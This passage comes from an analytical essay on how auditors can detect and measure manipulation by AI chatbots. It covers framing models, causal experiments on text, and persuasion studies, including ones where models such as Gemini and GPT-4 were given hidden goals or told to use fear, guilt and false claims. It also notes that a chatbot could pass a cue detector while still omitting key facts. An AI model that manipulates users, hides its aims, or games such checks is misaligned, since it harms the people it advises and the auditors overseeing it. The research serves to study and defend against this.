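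Without the framing, her odds triple from 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 to 1.29, a probability of 0.56. With the framing, they triple from 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 to 2.45, a probability of 0.71. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this multiplication into addition.

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| Framing only | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Evidence only | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.90 |

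In log-odds, the evidence adds 1.10 and the framing adds 0.65, whichever the auditor counts first. Framing accounts for 37% of the total shift.

In probabilities, the split between evidence and framing depends on which the auditor counts first. Here the difference is tiny, because framing adds 0.150 if counted first and 0.148 if counted second. Stronger evidence makes the difference large. If the likelihood ratio were 20, the evidence alone would raise the customer's probability to 0.90, and both together would raise it to 0.94. Framing would then add 0.15 if counted first but only 0.05 if counted second. In log-odds, it would still add 0.65 in either order.

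Log-odds cannot divide the decision itself between framing and evidence. Suppose the customer buys the warranty only if she thinks the probability that the laptop is unreliable is at least 0.60. Framing alone would raise her estimate to 0.45 and evidence alone to 0.56, but together they raise it enough that she buys. Removing either would have prevented the sale, so no percentage describes how much of it was due to framing.

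### What the model assumes away

The parts add up exactly because of the model's assumption that framing changes the prior but not the strength of the evidence. Real wording could change both. If a frightened customer treated the test result as though its likelihood ratio were 5, her final probability would be 0.80, and the extra 0.51 in log-odds could not be attributed to either part alone.

The sender also chooses the framing before learning the facts. This assumption fits a slogan, or an operator's standing instruction to sound enthusiastic, but a chatbot usually chooses its words after looking up the laptop's failure rate. Dütting and colleagues acknowledge that a framing that depends on the state works like a signal. Their definition therefore leaves out the situation Sher and McKenzie describe, in which the wording reveals what the speaker knows.

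The model also doesn't distinguish legitimate changes in the prior from illegitimate ones. Its mathematics is the same whether or not the mapping from framing to belief is Bayesian. A customer who draws a sensible inference from an honest speaker's wording and one who is alarmed by an exclamation mark could both move from 0.30 to 0.45. An auditor who called the whole 0.65 manipulation would be reintroducing the assumption that Sher and McKenzie dispute.

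In this model, framing affects only beliefs about the world. A vivid description of lost family photos might make a laptop breakdown feel much worse to a customer while her estimate of the failure rate stays at 5%. Guilt and flattery can also persuade her without changing her beliefs about the laptop. The model would show no framing effect in these cases, even if she bought the warranty.

### When the signals are text

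Li and colleagues drop the division between framing and signal. In their version of Bayesian persuasion, the state of the world is a written description and the signal is a whole text. In one example, a professor writes recommendation letters and wants every student hired. A third of the students are strong, and an employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one.

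In the classic numerical version, the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. Half of the recommended students are then strong, which is just enough for the employer to hire everyone recommended, or two thirds of all students. Li and colleagues replace the recommendation with a full letter. Language models play both roles, and the professor's strategy is a set of writing instructions, sorted into categories such as "Tone" with settings such as "Positive".

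To compare the letters with the numerical theory, the researchers had a language model score how strongly each letter supported the student, then rounded each score to the nearer extreme. With these scores, their method largely reproduced the classic solution. When they left the letters as free text, the method performed only slightly worse. But the employer was also a language model, so these results do not show how a human reader would respond.

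The two models treat tone differently. Dütting and colleagues would count a warm tone used for every student as framing, which can raise the employer's prior even though it carries no information about any particular student. Li and colleagues include the professor's writing instructions in the employer's prompt, to match the assumption that the receiver knows the sender's rule. A rational employer who knows that every letter is warm should ignore the warmth. In their tests, removing these instructions from the employer's prompt made little difference to how often the professor lied. They suggest this may be because a sender in repeated dealings needs a reputation for credibility anyway.

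An auditor could use the same kind of instruction to vary tone in a real chatbot, changing "Positive" to "Neutral" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The auditor would still need to check the facts afterwards, because a model told to sound positive about a weak student may also leave out the failed exam.

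## Experiments that change the wording and hold the facts fixed

An auditor can measure the effect of tone much as medical researchers measure the effect of a drug. The auditor writes two versions of a reply that differ only in tone, shows each one to a random half of a group of customers, and compares how many in each half buy. If *Y*(1) is a customer's decision after the frightening version and *Y*(0) is her decision after the calm one, the quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

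E[ *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) ]

No customer can make the decision under both versions, but randomly assigning customers to a version makes the two groups alike on average. Writing two versions that differ only in tone is harder.

### Fear and facts in a two-by-two design

Four of the five replies in the warranty table already form an experiment with two factors.

| | Without the facts | With the facts | Effect of the facts |
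|---|---|---|---|
| Without fear | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| With fear | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Effect of fear | +0.15 | +0.25 | |

Frightening wording adds 25 percentage points to sales when the reply gives the facts and 15 when it doesn't. One plausible reason is that customers who haven't seen the facts already overestimate the risk, which leaves less room for the wording to raise sales.

The average of the two framing effects depends on how often the chatbot gives the facts. It is 20 points for a chatbot that gives them in half of its replies, 24 points for one that gives them in 90%, and 16 points for one that gives them in 10%.

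The share due to fear also depends on which change the auditor counts first. The frightening reply without the facts leads to a sales rate 35 percentage points higher than the plain facts do. Fear accounts for 25 of those points if the auditor counts it first, and 15 if the auditor counts the removal of the facts first. Measuring in log-odds removed this kind of difference in the model of Dütting and colleagues, but it doesn't here, because fear adds 1.33 in log-odds with the facts and only 0.62 without them.

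A small experiment would probably miss the 10-point difference between the two effects of fear. With these purchase probabilities, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,650 customers across the four groups, compared with about 170 for the average effect of 20 points.

The 15-point effect also depends on the choice of baseline. The 0.35 in the top left cell comes from customers who received no advice, so the effect compares a frightening reply with no reply. Compared with the refusal to comment in the earlier example, the frightening reply adds only 5 points.

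### What a rewrite changes by accident

Auditors who need thousands of pairs will probably have a language model write them. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. It studies which features of a text affect its score from a reward model, a program developers use in training as a stand-in for human preferences.

To test their method, they needed a feature that should have no effect on the score, and they chose whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the typos caused the difference.

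Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the rewritten review so that it started with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Let *R* be the score and Re(*y*, *w*) a rewrite of text *y* that sets the feature to *w*, where 1 means present and 0 absent. For a text that has the feature, the two estimates are

one rewrite: *R*(*y*) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))

two rewrites: *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0))

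Both texts in the second line went through the rewriter, which corrected their typos. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews cost only about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect must simply add to the effect of the feature. An auditor could use the same procedure with customers' purchases in place of the score, but either assumption could fail.

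Suppose the original reply contains both the facts and an appeal to fear, and the rewriter drops the facts while making the tone calmer. The second rewrite restores the appeal to fear but not the facts.

| Comparison | Purchase probabilities | Estimated effect of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rewrite | 0.40 − 0.15 | 0.25 |
| One rewrite | 0.40 − 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Two rewrites | 0.50 − 0.35 | 0.15 |

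The second rewrite halves the error. The rest remains because the effects of fear and facts are not additive. The auditor correctly measured the effect of fear when the facts are absent, but the question was about its effect when they are present.

The assumption about direction is doubtful for tone. A model told to make a reply more frightening may well add something to be frightened of, such as a two-week wait for repairs, and remove it when told to make the reply calmer. Every frightening version then contains a claim that the calm versions lack, and rewriting twice doesn't cancel this difference.

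The auditor could grade the rewrites by how much else they changed and check whether the measured effect grows with the grade. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) uses a similar design. Each of its 7,996 readers saw human and AI paragraphs from cases where the AI had distorted the writing a little and cases where it had distorted it a lot, plus an off-topic control paragraph. The researchers could test whether any persuasive advantage of the AI text was larger where the distortion was greater.

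A rewriter can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a text nobody would write. GPT-4o turned one negative review positive by changing "worst" to "best", so the reviewer called the film "the best movie" but still gave it a 2 instead of a 1. Readers may react to the contradiction as well as to the sentiment. A warning about battery fires rewritten to sound cheerful would have the same problem.

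### Learning from texts that differ in many ways

Researchers can also collect many varied texts and use statistics to separate one feature from the rest, instead of creating matched pairs. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) set out an early framework for this. Its central tool is a codebook function, which compresses each text into a few measured features, such as whether a political candidate's biography mentions a career as a lawyer. The codebook function is an abstraction like the one used to group replies, and the researcher has to choose it in the same way.

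Fong and Grimmer ran an experiment of this type in 2016. They took 1,246 candidate biographies from Wikipedia and had 1,886 voters rate up to four each on a scale from 0 to 100. Biographies that mentioned military service tended to get higher ratings. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of military service. Random assignment made the readers of different biographies comparable, but the biographies that mentioned military service could also differ from the others in education, family and length.

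Later researchers, including Pryzant and colleagues in 2021, tried to adjust for everything else in the text. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and compared texts with similar lists. But a sufficiently detailed description of a text also reveals whether it has the feature of interest. If the description of a frightening warranty reply covers every word, for example, no calm reply will match it.

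Statisticians call the missing condition overlap. For every combination *u* of the other features, texts with and without the feature must both be possible:

P(*T* = *t* | *U* = *u*) > 0 for *t* = 0 and *t* = 1

where *T* is 1 if the text has the feature. If every shop that frightens its customers also hides the failure rate, no quantity of chat logs can reveal what fear does when customers know the rate.

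Imai and Nakamura try to remove the other differences without losing overlap. Their method has four steps:

1. An open-weight language model writes the texts, or repeats existing texts word for word.
2. Randomly chosen people read the texts and respond.
3. The researchers record the model's internal representation of each text and train a neural network to compress it into a shorter summary. The summary keeps whatever helps to predict people's responses beyond the feature itself.
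4. They compare the predicted responses to texts with and without the feature at the same value of the summary, average the differences, and correct for errors in the predictions.

An outside auditor can't see a commercial chatbot's internals, but can have an open model such as Llama 3 repeat the chatbot's replies and use that model's representation of them.

The method's main assumption is separability. The feature must not be fully determined by the text's other features, and changing it must not force any of them to change. Researchers must also be able to tell from the text alone whether it has the feature, and the model must always produce the same text from the same prompt. Imai and Nakamura stress that having a language model write the texts doesn't by itself keep the other features fixed. A model that has learned from real biographies will change other details when it adds military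 service to one.

In simulations, their estimates had smaller errors than those of the earlier methods. When they reanalysed the candidate experiment, they found that military experience did affect voters' ratings on average. To check for overlap, they suggest estimating from the summary how likely each text is to have the feature. Values close to 0 or 1 are a warning that the comparison lacks suitable counterparts.

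*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) treats the underlying problem as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. A more detailed description of the rest of the text is less likely to miss something that influences readers, but it makes matches harder to find. An auditor who sorted warranty replies into 24 groups or 672 faced much the same choice.

All these methods estimate the effect of a feature across many texts, so none can establish what one reply did to one customer. They were also first designed for single texts, although *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) notes that Nakamura and Imai have since extended their method to sequences of features and their positions. That extension could suit a chatbot that frightens a customer in one message and asks for the sale in the next.

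### When customers hear facts in the tone

Even with a clean pair of texts, part of the measured effect may come from what customers infer about the laptop from the tone.

The auditor can reduce this by stating the failure rate and the repair cost in both versions. A customer who has just read "5 in 100" has less reason to guess the rate from an exclamation mark. The two-by-two table's column with the facts stated is therefore the better test of fear. Guesses about the failure rate would not easily explain its 25 points unless customers doubted the stated figure.

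Customers may also disagree about the tone, with one finding "Careful!" alarming and another finding it friendly. Asking them and comparing the two groups would not be a fair test, because anxious people may be both quicker to hear alarm and keener on warranties. Imai and Nakamura suggest treating the randomly assigned wording as an instrument, a source of variation in what people perceive that is unrelated to who they are.

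For example, suppose 70% of customers find the frightening reply with the facts alarming, 20% find the plain facts alarming, and the frightening wording adds 25 sales per hundred customers. If no customer finds only the plain version alarming, the wording changes the perception of 50 customers in every hundred. Its effect on those customers' purchase rate is 25 / 50, or 50 percentage points.

That calculation assumes the wording affects sales only through perceived alarm. If the frightening version also draws attention to the cost of a repair, some of the 25 sales have another cause, and 50 points is an overestimate.

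### Which part of an AI's argument persuades people

Several experiments have tested whether chatbots persuade through facts or delivery. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight variations of a conversation in which GPT-4 tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, with 1,297 participants in total. The conversations still reduced belief when the researchers told participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, when the AI was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers instructed the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

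This is good evidence that the counterevidence was necessary, but weaker evidence that delivery made no difference. Eight equal groups would have had only about 160 people each, too few to detect small differences.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested delivery more directly with 955 people. GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief in either a neutral or a human-like tone. The researchers told half the participants they were talking to an AI and the rest they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference.

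A Bayes factor of about 518,000 favoured the explanation without tone and label, but the rival explanation had six extra terms, including every interaction, and Bayes factors penalise unnecessary terms. GPT-4o also wrote each conversation afresh, so the facts were similar across conditions but not identical.

Reflection, as well as counterevidence, can weaken a conspiracy belief. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that believers became less convinced after talking to a chatbot that prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in their beliefs.

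In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Opinions moved by 8.34 percentage points under the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 under an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning, both did worse than the plain instruction. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots likewise persuaded voters mainly with facts and evidence.

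These strategies changed both the content and the style. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information strategy, compared with fewer than ten with the other strategies. The experiment therefore can't show what effect moral reframing would have if the facts stayed the same.

In that version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims also fell from 78% to 62% under the information strategy. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to explain why the strategy was persuasive, because telling another model to invent information produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion. Still, an auditor who found that a model persuaded people with "information" could not conclude from this that the persuasion was honest.

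In the follow-up study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters in a series of experiments with 6,923 people. In one condition, they made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
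| Delay before each message | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |

The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had trained against the unconstrained one. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of how the conversation felt fell about half as much, by 6.8 points for feeling understood and 6.4 for enjoyment.

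Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The AI used fewer intensifying words than people did, so confident wording did not explain its advantage. At the 2025 slope of 0.30 points per claim, dropping 25 claims would reduce persuasion by about 7.5 points. The actual loss was 4.2 points, so extra claims probably matter less when there are already many.

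Accuracy again made little difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Making many claims might persuade because each claim adds a reason or because people take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish these explanations. That is a serious gap for a definition of manipulation, because giving someone more reasons is rational persuasion, but overwhelming her with claims she can't check may not be.

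### The same evidence with a different emphasis

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) came closer to holding the facts fixed. Its 240 participants ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. Real market data supported several rankings, and none was clearly right. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, chosen in advance without regard to the participant's own choice.

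A two-by-two experiment with 60 people per group varied whether the AI matched its style to the participant's personality and whether it framed its arguments around the participant's values and circumstances. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument stayed the same.

The share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2% with tailored arguments, which also roughly doubled the odds of a greater move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the style had no reliable effect. People who received tailored arguments noticed more influence from the AI, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

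The AI used a cautious investor's values to make a predetermined ranking appealing, and nobody had checked whether that ranking suited her. Its tailored arguments could be defended as good advice, since she has reason to care about risk, but it would have used her caution to argue for whichever ranking the researchers had assigned.

This result doesn't contradict the experiments in which facts accounted for most of the persuasion. People who believe a conspiracy theory are usually wrong about something that evidence can correct, whereas emphasis can more easily sway a choice between three comparable stocks. The study is also small. The 24-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of style. Matching someone's personality didn't involve frightening anyone, and neither did sounding human in the study by Boissin and colleagues,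 so the lack of an effect in those cases is weak evidence about the effect of fear in a sales pitch.

### Changing one message in a conversation

Most of these experiments gave the AI different instructions for a whole conversation. People then replied differently to its first messages, so the rest of the conversations differed too. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, avoided this by changing a single message. They took real conversations in which people asked an AI coach for help with the board game Othello, had a language model rewrite one of the player's messages, and replayed the coach's next reply. The earlier conversation, the board position and the coach stayed the same.

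For example, they changed "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" With the coach from the main study, such changes raised the share of replies that named the best move from 46% to 94%. Rewriting other messages the opposite way lowered the share from 94% to 74%. Adding a feature to messages that lack it can therefore have a different effect from removing it from messages that have it.

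The size of the effect also depended on the coach. The first kind of rewrite added 55 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but only 18 for Claude Sonnet 5. The rewrites also changed more than the wording, because the new question no longer mentions a7.

To test for manipulation, researchers would have to rewrite the chatbot's message and see how the person responds. They can run a model twice from the same point, but they can't do that with a customer. A shop could instead prepare two versions of the chatbot's next message during a live chat and send one at random. Each customer's earlier conversation would remain intact, and the two groups would be comparable up to that message.

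Replacing the customers with language models would be cheaper, but the simulated customers might not produce the same results as real ones. Li and colleagues found that when real players thought aloud, the odds that the coach simply told them the best move were less than half as high (odds ratio 0.44). When language models simulated the players, the odds were more than twice as high with thinking aloud (2.22). The researchers attribute the reversal to differences in how the simulated players wrote, such as naming board positions more often.

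## Definitions that need no list of alternative utterances

Every experiment on wording requires someone to write a second version of the message. An auditor could instead examine how a message influences its reader, test what goal the system was pursuing, or assess a chatbot's behavior over thousands of conversations. None of these approaches starts from a list of things the chatbot might have said, although each needs some other kind of comparison.

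### Judging how a message works

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by the route a message takes to changing someone's mind. On their account, an AI system's output is manipulative if it

1. is likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour;
2. exploits cognitive biases and rules of thumb, or misrepresents information;
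3. does so in a way likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

This definition handles two cases better than comparisons did. The invented story about exploding batteries scored zero under comparison because the customer would have bought the warranty with full information too. El-Sayed and colleagues would count it as a "process harm", which is harm done by the way a message influences someone, whatever she then decides. The urgent warning about a real battery fire exaggerates nothing and exploits no bias, so the definition doesn't count it as manipulation, even though its tone changes what many owners do.

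To make the definition usable, the researchers list mechanisms in six groups. They rate deception and "manipulative strategies", such as gaslighting and fearmongering, as the most likely to cause process harm. They rate personalisation lowest, because fitting a sound argument to someone's interests does not in itself weaken that person's judgement. Building rapport, seeming human, and altering the choice environment fall in between. The last of these includes decoys and cherry-picking, so the list covers the 200-euro "platinum" warranty, which a grouping by facts and tone would have left out.

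Many of these entries still contain a comparison. Fearmongering means exaggerating or inventing a danger, and a claim is exaggerated relative to the real danger. Cherry-picking means leaving out relevant information, so an auditor has to know what else the speaker could have reported. These comparisons are mostly with facts about the world, which are much easier to settle than what a neutral reply would have been. The third condition, that a message degrades someone's decision-making, is harder to apply because it requires some idea of how well the person would have decided without the message.

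El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who, in the same conversation, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames a client about their body. Working with mechanisms lets an auditor label the shaming without deciding whether the whole conversation was manipulative.

### Cues and effects in Google's experiment

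Akbulut and colleagues made part of this list countable by choosing eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about a person's surroundings, sowing doubt about her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They then ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

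Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into a riskier fund. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

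A second language model searched the public policy conversations for cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an out-group.

The researchers measured the effect on people separately. The table, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios, shows how many of those who started on the other side had switched by the end.

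| Subject | Information cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, the chatbot told to use cues produced them more than three times as often as the other chatbot, but it was not significantly better at getting people to switch sides, strengthen an existing view, sign a petition or donate money. Counting cues is therefore a poor way to predict how far a chatbot will change people's minds. In health, the chatbot told to use cues did change significantly more minds. But the researchers had validated their cue detector only on policy conversations and did not count cues in the other two subjects, so the evidence that cue counts predict effects poorly comes only from policy.

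The individual cues also differed in how they related to belief change, which was less common in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt and more common in those that maligned an out-group or raised doubt about a person's surroundings. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. Appeals to fear may still be effective, because the model determined when each cue appeared and may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting. To test this, researchers would have to assign the frightening message at random, which again means writing a calm version for comparison.

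Counting the cues in a reply requires no baseline, but measuring their effect does, and here the result depended heavily on the baseline. The cards alone strengthened the existing views of 17% of people in finance, 47% in public policy and 58% in health. In finance, the chatbot told to use cues did this for 49%, and its odds of success were 4.76 times those of the cards. If the finance cards had also reached 58%, the chatbot's 49% would have been below the baseline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they were presented as focus group reviews.

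Results from one country did not carry over well to another either. A cue's effect depends on who reads it, even though its definition is the same everywhere. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. In health and public policy, Indian participants strengthened their views less often but were more willing to act on them.

### When an appeal to fear is excessive

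Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as stimulating "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones. An auditor can check for exaggeration. If a chatbot tells a customer that half of these laptops break and the true rate is 5%, it has exaggerated the danger. To check "A breakdown could ruin you," the auditor would have to know something about the customer, because a 300-euro bill is a nuisance to most customers but a disaster for a few.

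There is no fixed standard for how frightened someone should be by a 5% chance of losing 300 euros. The auditor could compare the message with calmer ways of stating the same facts, but that again requires alternative utterances. Or the auditor could measure how worried people are after studying the facts at leisure, and count worry well above that level as excessive. This second method is a version of the fully informed customer, one of the candidate references for a whole reply.

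The comparison is narrower than before, though, because the auditor only has to decide how much alarm a particular danger warrants, not what the ideal shop assistant would say. People who disagree about whether anyone should insure a laptop could still agree that "ruin" is too strong a word for 300 euros.

The detector, a model that searched for cues, was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, mainly replies that an earlier version of the detector had flagged, it matched the labels of ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts also labelled a small sample of these harder cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.15 with the detector and −0.046, slightly below chance, with the ordinary raters.

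Akbulut and colleagues take the experts' closer agreement with the detector as a sign that the detector has captured a more stable idea of the cues, but agreement of 0.15 is barely better than chance. These figures suggest that a ruling on one borderline reply would depend heavily on who made it. They do not discredit the overall rates of 30.3% and 8.8%, because removing the easy cases lowers any measure of agreement.

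The eight cues also cover much less than the full list of mechanisms. Neither the decoy nor a calm reply that recommends the warranty but omits the failure rate contains any of them. A shop that wanted its chatbot to pass a check for the cues could train it to avoid them and still sell just as many warranties by leaving out the failure rate.

Labels can still help the person being manipulated. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that labels 17 manipulative tactics as they appear and explains what hidden aim they might serve. They tested it with 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw the labels and explanations moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those who did not.

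The disclosures combined the tactics with the hidden aim, so the result does not show how much the tactic labels contributed on their own. The researchers had also given the chatbot its aim, whereas an interface for ordinary chatbots would first have to detect whether there was one. In an early prototype, users could open examples of what an assistant without the hidden aim might have said. Showing an alternative reply seems to be a natural way to explain what is wrong with a tactic, which a label only names.

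### What the system does once it has the outcome

Ward and colleagues also define intention without a reference set of policies. An observer guarantees the outcome whatever the system does, then checks whether the system changes its behavior.

Let *M* be a situation and Γ(*M*) the policy that the system adopts in it. Let *M*ₒ be the same situation with the outcome *o* guaranteed. The system behaviourally intends *o* if

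Γ(*M*ₒ) ≠ Γ(*M*)

and if guaranteeing any less would not have changed the policy. The observer needs no list of alternatives and does not have to know the system's goal. The system itself supplies the second policy.

Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the system always chooses the best policy for its goal, whatever changes in its surroundings, and departs from the alternative policy only to gain something. Changes in behaviour reveal less about systems that are less like such an agent, such as a thermostat, which also changes what it does when the room is already warm.

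In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent still went to the end. Its behavior didn't change when it was guaranteed the coin, so it had not been heading for the end in order to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Anyone watching the screen can see whether an agent changes course.

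### Banana, apple and monkey

To show how the test works on text, Ward and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana" once. The user asked what to have for breakfast, and GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit that people put in smoothies. They then reran the conversation, but changed the user's question so that it already suggested a banana. GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a great choice and gave no more hints. By the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to say "banana", because its behaviour changed once that goal was already met.

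In a comparison case, the user suggested an apple. GPT-4 called an apple a good choice but then hinted at a yellow tropical fruit that monkeys love. It was still trying to elicit "banana", so the researchers conclude that it had not intended "apple".

A further version tested whether GPT-4 intended the means to an end. The researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, then turned to bananas once the user had mentioned a monkey. By the same test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a step towards saying "banana".

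This result is unsurprising, since the researchers had written the goal into the instructions. These 2024 demonstrations cover only a handful of conversations and are useful mainly for showing what the test requires. The apple case is the most instructive. GPT-4's second reply differs from its first in content as well as wording, because it praises apples and mentions monkeys. Ward and colleagues say they treat a policy as changed when the replies differ in meaning. Applied strictly, that rule would count the apple reply as a change, which would mean GPT-4 intended the user to say "apple". The researchers get the sensible answer because they in effect sort replies into those that hint at a banana and those that do not, and put both replies in the first class.

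### Side effects of the added sentence

In another example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, so the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues give two readings of this result. The first is that the test is wrong, because GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. They compare this with a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The second reading is that the test is right, and GPT-4 knew what it was translating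 but put helpfulness first until the explicit mention of C-4 made it more cautious.

Both readings start from the fact that the added sentence guaranteed the outcome and also named the explosive. A researcher can move a coin in a video game without changing anything else, but the usual way to guarantee an outcome in a conversation is to mention it, and the mention itself can change the reply.

An auditor can check for this by adding a different sentence. For the translation, the user could say that the text is about C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used two controls of this kind when it interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move and added a sentence. The test sentence asserted that the model's second choice was correct. One control supported its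 first choice, and the other had a similar form but named no move. The paper could therefore attribute the test sentence's effect mainly to what it asserted rather than to the presence of extra text.

### Replies that differ on every run

A chatbot that samples its words rarely writes the same long reply twice, even to the same question. If any difference in the text counted as a change of behaviour, the test would classify almost every outcome held fixed as one the chatbot intended.

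Sorting replies into classes helps, but chance can still mislead an auditor who compares single replies. The invented chatbot frightens 60% of its customers and gives the rest the plain facts. Even if guaranteeing the sale doesn't change its behavior, two replies drawn at random will fall into different classes 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. An auditor who compares only one pair would therefore infer a nonexistent intention almost half the time.

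Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) restate the test for language models in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They take a reply *r*, change the conversation so that the outcome is certain, sample a new reply *r*′, and check whether the two differ in meaning. They note that a random model's second reply may differ by chance, which shouldn't count as evidence of intention. They therefore look for consistent changes over many cases, turn off random sampling, and have the model choose from a short list of answers.

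In one case, a user has a headache, and the model can suggest a painkiller, rest in a quiet room or a drink of alcohol. The researchers then state that the user has already taken a painkiller. A model that switches from the painkiller to another helpful suggestion gets a point for intending to help. The largest models came close to a perfect score. In a separate test, the unethical options included spreading rumours about a superior to get that person's job. None of the models consistently chose such options only when the goal called for them. Random choice would produce that pattern a quarter of the time, which gave the researchers a baseline for judging the scores.

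"Changed its behaviour" is easy to judge here because GPT-4 wrote a short list of possible answers in advance, with labels such as "helpful". But this is again a list of alternatives that someone chose and sorted, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may not reflect real situations.

With free text, an auditor can compare frequencies. Suppose the chatbot frightens 60% of undecided customers and only 5% of those who say they have already bought the warranty. A drop that large over a few hundred conversations could not plausibly be chance. The auditor still has to define "frightens", but one yes-or-no label is much easier to define than 672 groups of replies.

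### Which intentions would be manipulative

Intending a sale does not make a chatbot manipulative. An honest adviser who recommends a warranty would also stop once the customer had bought one, so by this test, good advice and a scare tactic have the same intention behind them. The original definition had this limitation too.

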